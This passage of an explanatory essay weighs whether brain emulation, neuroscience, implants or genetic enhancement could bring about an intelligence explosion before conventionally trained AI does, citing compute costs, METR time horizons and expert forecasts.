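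Most of those operations would be unnecessary, though. Cortical neurons fire only a few times a second on average, so nothing happens at a given synapse during almost every step. A more efficient program would update the synapse only when a spike arrived, using about 100 operations. At one spike a second, that means 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

Memory then becomes the limit, as Zanichelli and colleagues also report for mammalian brains. The computer has to store the strength and recent history of every synapse, even when the synapse is inactive. The post estimates that this would take 1 to 3.5 petabytes with plasticity included (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. In the table, the first three columns of figures are the post's rounded estimates. The last column divides 40 million by the number of chips, because the post forecasts that the world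 will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026.

| Treatment of weak synapses | Memory (petabytes) | H100s per copy | Cost per hour | Copies on all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 3.5 | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave out some | 2 | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| Leave out most | 1 | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |

These figures are probably optimistic. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing its weakest synapses, so the second and third rows are partly guesses. If a brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give, the estimate of 20,000 chips rises to nearly 120,000. The best check on these figures is a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons, much simpler than the ones assumed here, which ran on 14,000 graphics chips and took about two minutes to simulate one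 second.

Even if the middle row is right, copies would be poor value. The post estimates that 20,000 chips could run a copy at up to about five times human speed. At $2 per chip per hour, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000 at that speed and $40,000 at human speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. All the AI chips in the world could run 2,000 copies at the faster speed, which would do the work of 10,000 people. The chips would cost $80 million an hour, enough to hire 400,000 senior professionals.

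### A tenfold speed-up

With the brute-force program, running a copy at ten times human speed would take 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 2.1 million H100s for processing alone. The better program would need far fewer chips, but they couldn't finish each step fast enough. If 20,000 chips share a brain, each has 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. A step can last 100 microseconds at human speed but only 10 at ten times that speed, which isn't enough time to update even the neurons.

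One could divide the brain among 40,000 chips instead. Each chip would need 5.7 microseconds for its neurons, leaving about 4 for the synapses and exchanging spikes with the other chips. That might just be possible, since a message takes about a microsecond to cross the network and come back. But the copy would cost $80,000 an hour, and the world's AI chips could run only 1,000 such copies. Together, these would do no more work than 2,000 copies at five times human speed.

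At Hanson's thousandfold speed, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, less time than a message takes, and adding chips wouldn't help. The post's assumption that all the chips must exchange data at every step may be too strict. A spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach its target in the fly model, so the chips could exchange spikes less often. Even so, at a thousandfold speed-up they would barely have time for one exchange before the spikes were due. Each of the 20,000 chips would also have to update its neurons about a hundred times faster than an H100 can, so ems as fast as Hanson's would probably need a different kind of computer.

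### Would the first copies have to wait?

A working human emulation produced today could not start an intelligence explosion through speed or numbers until hardware became cheaper. One per cent of the world's AI chips could run about 20 copies. At five times human speed, they would do the work of 100 people, but the large chip companies already employ thousands of engineers. A government might pay for the copies anyway, to study them or to keep an exceptional scientist at work, but this would do little to speed up research unless somebody also found a way to improve them.

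The price of computing may fall a long way, however, before anyone produces a copy. It would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 for a copy to cost no more than a senior professional, which would take 11 to 15 years if the price halved every two years. The scientists whom the Allen Institute cited expected a human emulation in perhaps a few decades. After 30 years of such halvings, an hour of emulation that would cost $40,000 today would cost about $1.20. The price might well fall more slowly, because memory is what has to become cheaper, and engineers may not be able to keep up that pace for so long.

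How suddenly the change happens therefore depends largely on which part of the technology comes last. If the scans and models were ready first, the number of copies would grow gradually as hardware became cheaper, and people would have years to see it coming. If cheap hardware came first, the owners of the first successful copy could make thousands or millions more as quickly as they could obtain chips, because they would have to scan the brain only once. Something like Hanson's economy could then begin suddenly.

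Better programs could have the same effect as cheaper chips. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's abilities, which is 14,000 times fewer than in the detailed scenario. To get near that figure, engineers would have to replace much of the simulated biology with something simpler that gave the same results. They might reproduce a few seconds of behaviour this way, but showing that the simplified copy still learned and reasoned like the original after a year would be much harder.

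## Could partial knowledge of the brain lead there through better AI or enhanced people?

Brain science might lead to a singularity without a complete map of the brain, either by giving AI researchers new ideas or by helping doctors and engineers make people more capable. Making people more capable covers the last two routes on Vinge's list. AI researchers have borrowed ideas from neuroscience since the 1940s, and some paralysed patients already control computers through brain implants.

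### What AI took from the brain

The artificial neuron is the clearest example of an idea AI took from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons could carry out logical operations, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt showed that such networks could recognize patterns. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and sends on a signal that depends on the total. This keeps the idea that connections differ in strength but leaves out almost everything else about a real neuron.

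Convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision, were based on more specific findings about the brain. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that individual neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in particular small patches of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their findings in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture. A 5-by-5 grid has 25 weights and fits into a 28-by-28 picture in 576 positions, so using separate weights for each position would mean learning 14,400 weights instead of 25.

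The Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman doubts that this design came from the brain. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), he points out that the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded differed in shape and responded to patches ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across. The shared weights that made the networks practical therefore contradicted the biology. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, think engineers did copy nature here, because the retina has only about 100 types of neuron and repeats each type, with the same circuits, across the visual field. They are right that the eye uses a similar method, but Gershman's history is more convincing because Fukushima worked from recordings of the cortex.

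Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, has a similar history. In its best-known method, temporal difference learning, a program keeps an estimate V of the future reward it can expect from each situation. After each step it calculates an error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that discounts later rewards. It then moves V(now) in the direction of the error. If γ is 1 and the program expected a total of 5 but has reached a situation worth 8 without any reward on the way, the error is +3 and it raises its estimate.

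Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of this theory, were also trying to explain how animals learn. But Gershman notes that they had largely the same animal data in 1981 as in 1990, and applied the method to animals only after Sutton had worked it out as an engineering problem. The best biological evidence came in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz and two colleagues reported that dopamine neurons seem to signal this kind of error, becoming more active after an unexpected reward and less active when an expected one fails to arrive.

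Programs that learn by reinforcement often store past experiences and train on them again. This method, experience replay, dates from 1992, two years before a well-known report that cells in a rat's hippocampus repeat patterns of waking activity during sleep. DeepMind used experience replay in 2015 in a program that learned to play Atari games. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had trained as a neuroscientist, and *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis and colleagues, 2017) calls the brain the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Brain research may have encouraged DeepMind to use a method that engineers already had. Gershman thinks neuroscience is most useful when it supports existing methods like this, because an algorithm found in both a machine and a brain is probably on the right track.

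### How much did later progress owe to neuroscience?

The 2026 forum post that priced brain scans and copies also lists 20 major innovations in deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial networks. It rates neuroscience as a strong influence on two of them, the neural network itself and the convolutional network, and as a weak influence on five, including temporal difference learning and experience replay. It finds no influence on the other 13, which include backpropagation and all seven innovations after 2014.

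The most important of those seven is the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each word in a text, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and mixes in information from each in proportion. Engineers call this "attention", and Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, describe it as loosely inspired by attention in the brain. The resemblance is slight, because a transformer weighs thousands of words at once, whereas a person at a party can follow only one conversation. Engineers then found that transformers improved predictably with more data, computing power and artificial neurons, none of which required learning anything new about the brain.

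The forum post's list is one person's judgement, and it probably understates neuroscience's past contribution to AI. It counts the neural network as one innovation out of 20, although most of the other 19 are ways of building or training neural networks. The timing of neuroscience's contributions matters most for a forecast. The largest are decades old, and AI's recent progress has needed little new help from the field.

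### The case for NeuroAI

Zador and 26 co-authors, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, agree that the exchange between neuroscience and AI has slowed. They consider this a missed opportunity and want governments and companies to fund "NeuroAI", research that uses neuroscience to improve AI. They also propose an "embodied Turing test". An artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

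Their reasoning comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who believed that abstract thought is a recent trick built on much older skills of perceiving and moving. If so, an AI that matched animals would be fairly close to human intelligence. AI has since developed in a different order, and programs could write essays and computer code before robots were as agile as squirrels. An intelligence explosion also depends more on designing computers than on physical skills such as building dams, although machines that had to build their own chip factories would need dexterity.

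Zador and colleagues have a better argument about energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-3's owner could train it once and run as many copies as it liked. But if brain research showed engineers how to save even part of that energy, the same power stations could support many more artificial minds. Gershman also thinks biology may help save energy. He suggested that the directors of a new AI institute at Harvard limit its computers to the power of a light bulb, but they didn't adopt the limit.

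More recent advocates still write mostly about potential. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, say that neuroscience and AI have been only loosely connected, and expect NeuroAI to make AI more capable and efficient. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes adding three features of mammalian brains to large AI models: learning through action, building complex ideas and plans from simpler parts, and memory for particular events. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, suggests that neuroscientists should instead learn from AI by checking whether its principles also operate in the brain.

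Gershman doubts that researchers can find new principles just by looking at brains, because they need a theory to know what to look for. Neuroscientists have usually taken their theories from other fields. Engineers, for example, developed information theory before biologists used it to study neurons. The microprocessor experiment described earlier supports his view, since the researchers had perfect data and still couldn't work out how the chip processed information. If he is right, a complete connectome would do little for AI until somebody had a good idea of what to look for in it.

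### Has brain data improved AI?

The newest experiments put brain data directly into AI systems. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the male fly's map as the wiring of an artificial network. They kept the connections fixed and trained the strength of each one. The network got 92.8 per cent of new addition problems right, within a limited range of numbers. Networks with shuffled connections, in which each neuron still sent and received the same number, averaged 67.9 per cent. On a task of matching scenes to descriptions with a 100-word vocabulary, the fly's wiring scored 61.6 per cent and the shuffled wiring 44.2 per cent.

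These gains are large, but they are measured only against scrambled versions of the fly's wiring. They suggest that the real wiring contains some structure that is surprisingly useful for tasks no fly performs. They don't show that it is better than a network an engineer would design, or than a pocket calculator, which adds without error. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) has a similar limitation. It compares the fly's wiring with randomized networks on tasks such as recognizing shapes and judging numbers of objects, and finds that the real wiring does best among networks that use little wiring. Saving wire helps an animal, which has to grow and feed every connection, but connections in software have no length, so such a design may be of little use to a programmer.

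Other researchers train AI models on recordings of people's brains. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that speech models tuned this way never did worse on later tasks than the same models without the tuning. They improved with more data and eventually matched models tuned with the help of a language model. Brain recordings are therefore useful training data, but collecting them requires volunteers and scanners, and in this case they had no advantage over using a language model.

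*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests whether language models get better at language if their internal activity predicts human brain activity more closely. Models trained to increase this match did better in every setting than comparison models trained to preserve it, but the original models, which had neither kind of extra training, still did best in some settings. None of these results is close to an advance on the scale of the convolutional network, let alone the transformer.

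### A hundred million dollars for a day

The forum post estimates that spending $100 million on brain emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Suppose that advanced AI is T years away and that neuroscience contributes a fraction F of the progress towards it. If the world spends N dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, an extra $100 million is a share of 100 million/(N × T) of all such spending until then. The time saved is therefore

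F × T × 100 million/(N × T) = F × 100 million/N years.

T cancels out, so the answer is the same whether advanced AI is five years away or twenty. The post's central guess is that F is 3 per cent and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending, which gives 0.0021 years, or 0.8 days. Its low and high guesses give 0.2 and 4 days.

Most of the uncertainty is in F. The author's best single guess is zero, and the 3 per cent is an average that allows for the chance of something larger. One reason for the low figure is that AI companies would otherwise be foolish not to spend far more on neuroscience. That is weak evidence, because neuroscientists publish most of their discoveries, so a company can benefit from them without paying. The post is also inconsistent about N. It puts yearly spending on relevant neuroscience at $1 billion to $2 billion in this calculation but at $2 billion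 to $4 billion in another. At $3 billion, the time saved falls to about nine hours.

An average can also hide a rare breakthrough. In the post's example, neuroscience has a 20 per cent chance per decade of discovering something AI researchers have missed and saving them five years. That averages one year saved per decade, so F would be 10 per cent, and $100 million would save two or three days. Someone who believed those odds would still have good reason to want much more neuroscience, since a one-in-five chance of bringing a singularity five years closer is not small. The calculation also assumes that emulation research is worth as much to AI as other neuroscience, and nobody has evidence either way.

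### Brain implants and ten bits a second

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine. Engineers measure its speed in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A person who picks one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second conveys 10 bits per second, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Implants have improved quickly by this measure. Zheng and Meister report that one system decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. A later one decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second by the same reckoning. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays figures from the company Neuralink, which had 21 users by January 2026. Several had controlled a cursor at more than the 8 to 10 bits a second that an able-bodied person reaches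 with a mouse, one of them in his first week.

This result is valuable for someone who cannot move, but it only restores an ordinary ability. Zheng and Meister give a reason to expect that implants won't go far beyond that. They collected measurements of human performance from almost a century of research and found that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

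Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, players memorize the cube before solving it blindfolded. One champion memorized the arrangement, which contains 65 bits of information, in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A champion at memorizing packs of cards reached 18 bits a second. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can send more than a billion bits a second, so the brain must discard nearly all of what it receives. Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has said that people need a faster link to computers because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate through such a link at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would be enough.

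Ten bits a second is a rough figure, since some of their own entries are higher, including 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognizing objects. Even 50 is only five times as fast as typing. The implant company Paradromics claims in *Think Fast* that its device can transfer over 200 bits a second, but that figure measures the device. In an article for the same company, *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts that human perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits a second.

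Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out faster thought within the brain. But an implant that reads more of the brain also picks up words the user has considered and rejected. The user still has to choose what to say, and that choice may be the slow part. Jiang also doubts that implants could load a skill such as playing the piano into a person's brain, because the skill depends on that person's hands, muscles and senses as well as the cortex.

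The number of bits a person produces per second is a poor measure of intelligence, since a mathematician typing a proof and someone typing gossip may both produce 10. A researcher who spends a fifth of the working day entering text would work only 1.25 times as fast if an implant made text entry instantaneous.

Vinge thought a link through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the nerve can already carry up to 100 million, so the eye is not what limits people. Vinge also imagined giving animal embryos an electronic connection that their brains could grow around, which might produce new senses and abilities. He expected no success in the first years.

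A deeper understanding of the brain could matter more than a better implant. Nobody knows why people can pursue only one line of thought at a time, though the senses handle thousands of signals in parallel. If neuroscientists found the cause and a way to change it, a chess player might examine a dozen lines of play at once. That would be an increase in intelligence, but nobody has proposed a way to achieve it.

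### Genes and drugs

Drugs offer less. Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate help tired people stay alert, but in healthy, rested people they produce only small average gains on some tests of memory and attention. These gains don't compound, because taking one drug doesn't make the next one more effective. A new drug typically takes a decade or more to develop and test.

Selecting embryos could have a larger effect. Clinics can score embryos from fertility treatment on the many genetic variants that are statistically associated with intelligence. If parents choose the highest-scoring embryo, the expected gain is

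i × r × σ,

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the genetic differences among their embryos, r is how well the score tracks those differences, and i is how far the best of the group usually stands above the average. For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. If σ were 7.5 IQ points and r were 0.3, the parents would gain about 3.5 points. With perfect prediction they would gain 11.5. The values of σ and r are only illustrations, but they show why one round of selection is unlikely to produce superhuman children.

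This method depends on statistics about genes and test scores, so, like most modern AI, it doesn't require anyone to understand the brain. It is also very slow. A child conceived in 2026 would probably not begin a research career until about 2050, five years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. In principle, laboratories could grow eggs and sperm from the cells of selected embryos and repeat the selection several times before a birth. Nobody has yet produced a child this way, and it wouldn't shorten the time the child needs to grow up.

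### Could either route feed on itself?

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement must quickly help produce the next. Brain science and AI help each other a little. For example, AI now traces neurons for the people who make connectomes. But if neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of AI's progress, doubling the speed of neuroscience makes AI progress only 3 per cent faster. Even if neuroscience accounted for 10 per cent and AI made it ten times as fast, AI progress would not quite double. A great discovery about the brain might still set off an explosion by giving AI researchers the one idea they lacked, but machines would then improve machines without needing more brain research.

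Biological enhancement is far too slow to accelerate itself in this way. If each generation of selected children became scientists 20 per cent more productive than their parents, and a generation lasted 25 years, their productivity would grow by about 0.7 per cent a year, which is slower than most economies grow. A few exceptional people might make a large difference, as Turing did, but probably by inventing better machines rather than by improving biological enhancement.

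Implants could improve faster than that, because engineers can design a new one every few years. But if thought itself is the limit, each new model would bring less benefit than the one before. Vinge hoped to see people combined with computers, for example as teams at chess tournaments. For some years such teams beat programs playing alone, until the programs became so strong that a human partner had little to add. The same could happen in research if computers keep improving while their human partners still think at 10 bits a second.

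## Will machines built without a brain map get there first?

In 2011 Allen and Greaves argued that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Since then, AI companies have built systems without a map of the brain that do hours of skilled work and solve research-level mathematics problems. Highly capable software therefore did not require advances in brain science first. Whether it can set off an intelligence explosion is still open, because there is no clear sign that one has begun.

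### Capable software without a brain map

A large language model starts as an artificial neural network with random weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and further training rewards it for completing tasks correctly. Engineers choose the network's design, the data and the rewards, but they don't write out the steps for finding a bug or proving a theorem. The artificial neuron came from brain science, but nobody needed a connectome to train these networks.

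METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

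An increase from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months is nearly eight doublings, or one about every four and a half months. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with a 200-fold increase.

Progress in mathematics was even more abrupt. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43, or 97.6 per cent. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

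The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can explain little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the early score on the remaining problems would still have been less than 9 per cent.

According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves doubted this route partly because they thought AI research was not improving exponentially. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, so they appear to have been wrong about the pace of AI.

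Someone could defend them by pointing out that language models copied human thought in a sense, because they learned much of what people know about reasoning from the books, proofs and programs that people produced. But the models learned from the results of that thought, without any scientist having to explain how the writers' brains worked. Kurzweil described a similar scenario in 2001, in which machines read the world's books.

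Another possible defence is that Allen and Greaves were talking about a singularity, not tests. METR's tasks have clear standards of success and FrontierMath's problems have answers that a computer can check, but scientific research often has neither. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the main reason for thinking that a singularity must wait for brain science, which was that nobody could write capable software without it.

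The claim that a singularity requires brain science remains untested, because only a singularity that happened without brain science could refute it outright. Anyone who still believes the claim now needs a different argument. They would have to identify an ability that an intelligence explosion requires, that current methods can't produce, and that engineers can get only by studying the brain.

### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

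An intelligence explosion should show up first in AI research, since it begins when AI systems help to design better ones. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

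Leading a quarter of the work wouldn't by itself make research much faster. If the models did their 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74 per cent of its former time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed in this way, the models would have to do half the work instantly.

The models may also help people with the other 74 per cent, so the true speed-up could be larger. But Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it launched in September 2026. This is evidence against an explosion already being under way at Anthropic, but a smaller feedback effect could still exist and might grow. Its growth would depend on whether the models improve faster than the remaining research problems get harder.

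A shrinking doubling time would be another sign. In METR's January table, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days counting only from 2024. Later estimates are longer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), and Anthropic gives roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

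The pace therefore seems to have picked up around 2024, but it hasn't clearly picked up further since. AI companies also bought far more computing power in those years, which could explain the faster pace even if AI models contributed nothing to the research. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the best available test has become much less useful just as AI models have begun to do a noticeable share of AI research.

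Even without an explosion, AI could become very capable soon. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) around May 2027 and a year (2,000 hours) around July 2028. These dates extrapolate the trend and don't predict that it will continue, and a model that fails half the time would still need checking. Vinge also expected each step to take less time than the one before, whereas this calculation assumes a constant doubling time.

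### Is something still missing?

Some prominent researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

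The alternatives LeCun and Marcus propose don't depend on mapping the brain. LeCun wants machines that learn how the world behaves, largely from video, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. He co-authored a call for more NeuroAI, so he evidently thinks brain research could help, but engineers can work on his proposal now. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach that draws more on logic and psychology than on neuroscience. Even if both are right that something is missing, Allen and Greaves could be wrong that finding it requires understanding the brain.

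Continual learning is probably the best candidate for an ability that brains have and machines lack. A person keeps learning throughout a working life, often from a few examples, while the weights of a typical language model stay fixed between rounds of training. Neuroscientists might discover how brains learn this way before engineers find their own method. But a connectome would be a poor place to look, because it leaves out the rules by which synapses change.

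In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 forum post that priced brain scans, djbinder argues that evolution could use only the learning methods that chemistry allows, and that much of the brain does jobs unrelated to abstract thought. Better designs for abstract thought therefore probably exist, which is a reason to expect that engineers won't need the brain's methods. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that people will find a better design before they learn to copy the brain.

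### Forecasts of a human brain emulation

If AI research stalled, brain emulation might still provide another route, so it matters how far away it is. Sandberg and Bostrom sometimes get the credit for a forecast that gives human emulation a 50 per cent chance by 2064. The date comes from a later paper by one of them alone. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible histories of the technology by choosing the uncertain quantities at random. In each history, an emulation arrives at

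T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

which is the date when the last of the three becomes good enough.

Sandberg chose the range for each quantity. The level of detail an emulation needs varies around the electrical behaviour of single neurons, and the computer budget runs from $1 million to $1 billion. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years of the paper and then takes about a decade. The time needed for neuroscience varies much more, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate it.

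Half of the successful histories produced an emulation before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 per cent did so before 2040. Sandberg gives 2064 as the middle date "if it ever arrives", which excludes the 20 per cent of histories in which computers never became powerful enough. Including those, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent.

An earlier version of the paper gave 2059 but was no more optimistic, because 51 per cent of its histories never succeeded, so the overall chance by 2059 was just under 25 per cent. The results changed because Sandberg switched to different data on the past price of computing. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected to the earlier version's assumption that the price would soon stop falling for good.

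Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the histories in the later version, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. That ordering now looks doubtful, because modellers of the worm and the fly have enough computing power but lack measurements. Sandberg warned readers to be very sceptical of the predictions, since they mostly combine his own guesses.

In *Will We Hit a Wall*, Alstott (2014) objects more generally that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies an emulation would need, and that the omitted ones may develop slowly. Sandberg's model, for example, has no separate date for a simulated body and surroundings, which *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) counts among four essential technologies. Since an emulation can't be built until the slowest of its required technologies is ready, adding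 a requirement to the formula can only make the date later or leave it unchanged.

Schons gives an earlier date in his essay for Asimov Press. On optimistic assumptions, he expects a convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both forecasts depend on someone first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. He says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that forecast, and that costs could be ten times as high. He estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, so his forecast of tens of billions for the whole emulation assumes that prices will fall.

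He considered whether AI might bring these dates forward. He expects it to help greatly with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve tissue and chemistry. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will speed up brain emulation as much as it has sped up programming. The argument is weaker if AI systems can also design the experiments and run the laboratories.

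### What neuroscientists expect

The people who make such forecasts tend to work on emulation, so it helps to know what other neuroscientists think. In *What are memories made of*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. One group had published research on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and the other had abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey team offered each engram expert $75 and each person from COSYNE $20.

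The survey received 312 responses, 33 from engram experts and 279 from the COSYNE group, and 230 people completed it. A model counted as an emulation only if nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. For each species, respondents chose the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that an emulation would exist. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10 per cent confident | 50 per cent confident | 90 per cent confident |
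|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are rough because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. The response rates were also low, at 12.1 per cent for the engram experts and 7.3 per cent for the COSYNE group. People with strong views on emulation might have been more likely to reply, though this is less of a concern because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

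The respondents were also unsure whether a map would be enough. They gave a median probability of 40 per cent that a perfectly preserved brain, together with general data about its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The figure rose to 62 per cent if recordings made while the same animal was alive were added. Still, only about a tenth of them gave less than a 10 per cent chance that human emulation would ever be possible.

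Neuroscientists in general seem much less optimistic than emulation researchers. The median survey respondent did not expect an emulation of even the worm until 2045, while the scientists cited by the Allen Institute expect full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish by 2034. Emulation researchers know the methods best, but they also have more reason to be hopeful about them. The survey partly guards against that bias, although many respondents may have thought little about emulation before answering.

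### Forecasts of human-level AI

The dates for AI are mostly earlier, but they depend heavily on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding one when it surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, requiring an AI to beat 90 per cent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In the published results, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such an AI existed before 2100.

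If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Like Sandberg's 2064, these dates are conditional. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive by then, the experts' chance of human-level AI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. But the Institute also says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

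*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of forecast, including a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Language models drafted most of the report for the research organization RAND, and people checked and revised it. The surveyed researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, while a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the two surveys, and a forecast that changes so much in one year is a weak basis for any argument.

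| Forecast | Made in | Middle date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human emulation, by Sandberg | 2014 | 2064 | if it ever arrives |
| Human emulation, by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' respondents | 2024 | 2125 | none |
| Machines better than people at every task, by AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 | if science continues without major disruption |
| Full automation of labour, by AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 | if science continues without major disruption |
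| Human-level AI, by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | 2050 | if it arrives before 2100 |

The neuroscientists' date of 2125 for a human emulation is better compared with the AI researchers' date of 2047 for machines better than people at every task, which is 78 years earlier, than with their date of 2116 for the full automation of labour. An emulation would have a person's abilities whether or not anyone employed it, while full automation also requires companies to replace their workers.

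Schons's most optimistic date for emulation, the late 2040s, overlaps with the Institute's median date for AI. So emulation could come first, but only if everything in brain science went well and AI progress slowed sharply. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power put human-level AI in the 2030s, earlier than even the most optimistic emulation forecast.

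The two sets of dates are also linked. If human-level AI arrived in the 2030s, it could do much of the research that emulation needs, and a human brain emulation might follow long before 2125.

### AI first, then a copy of a brain

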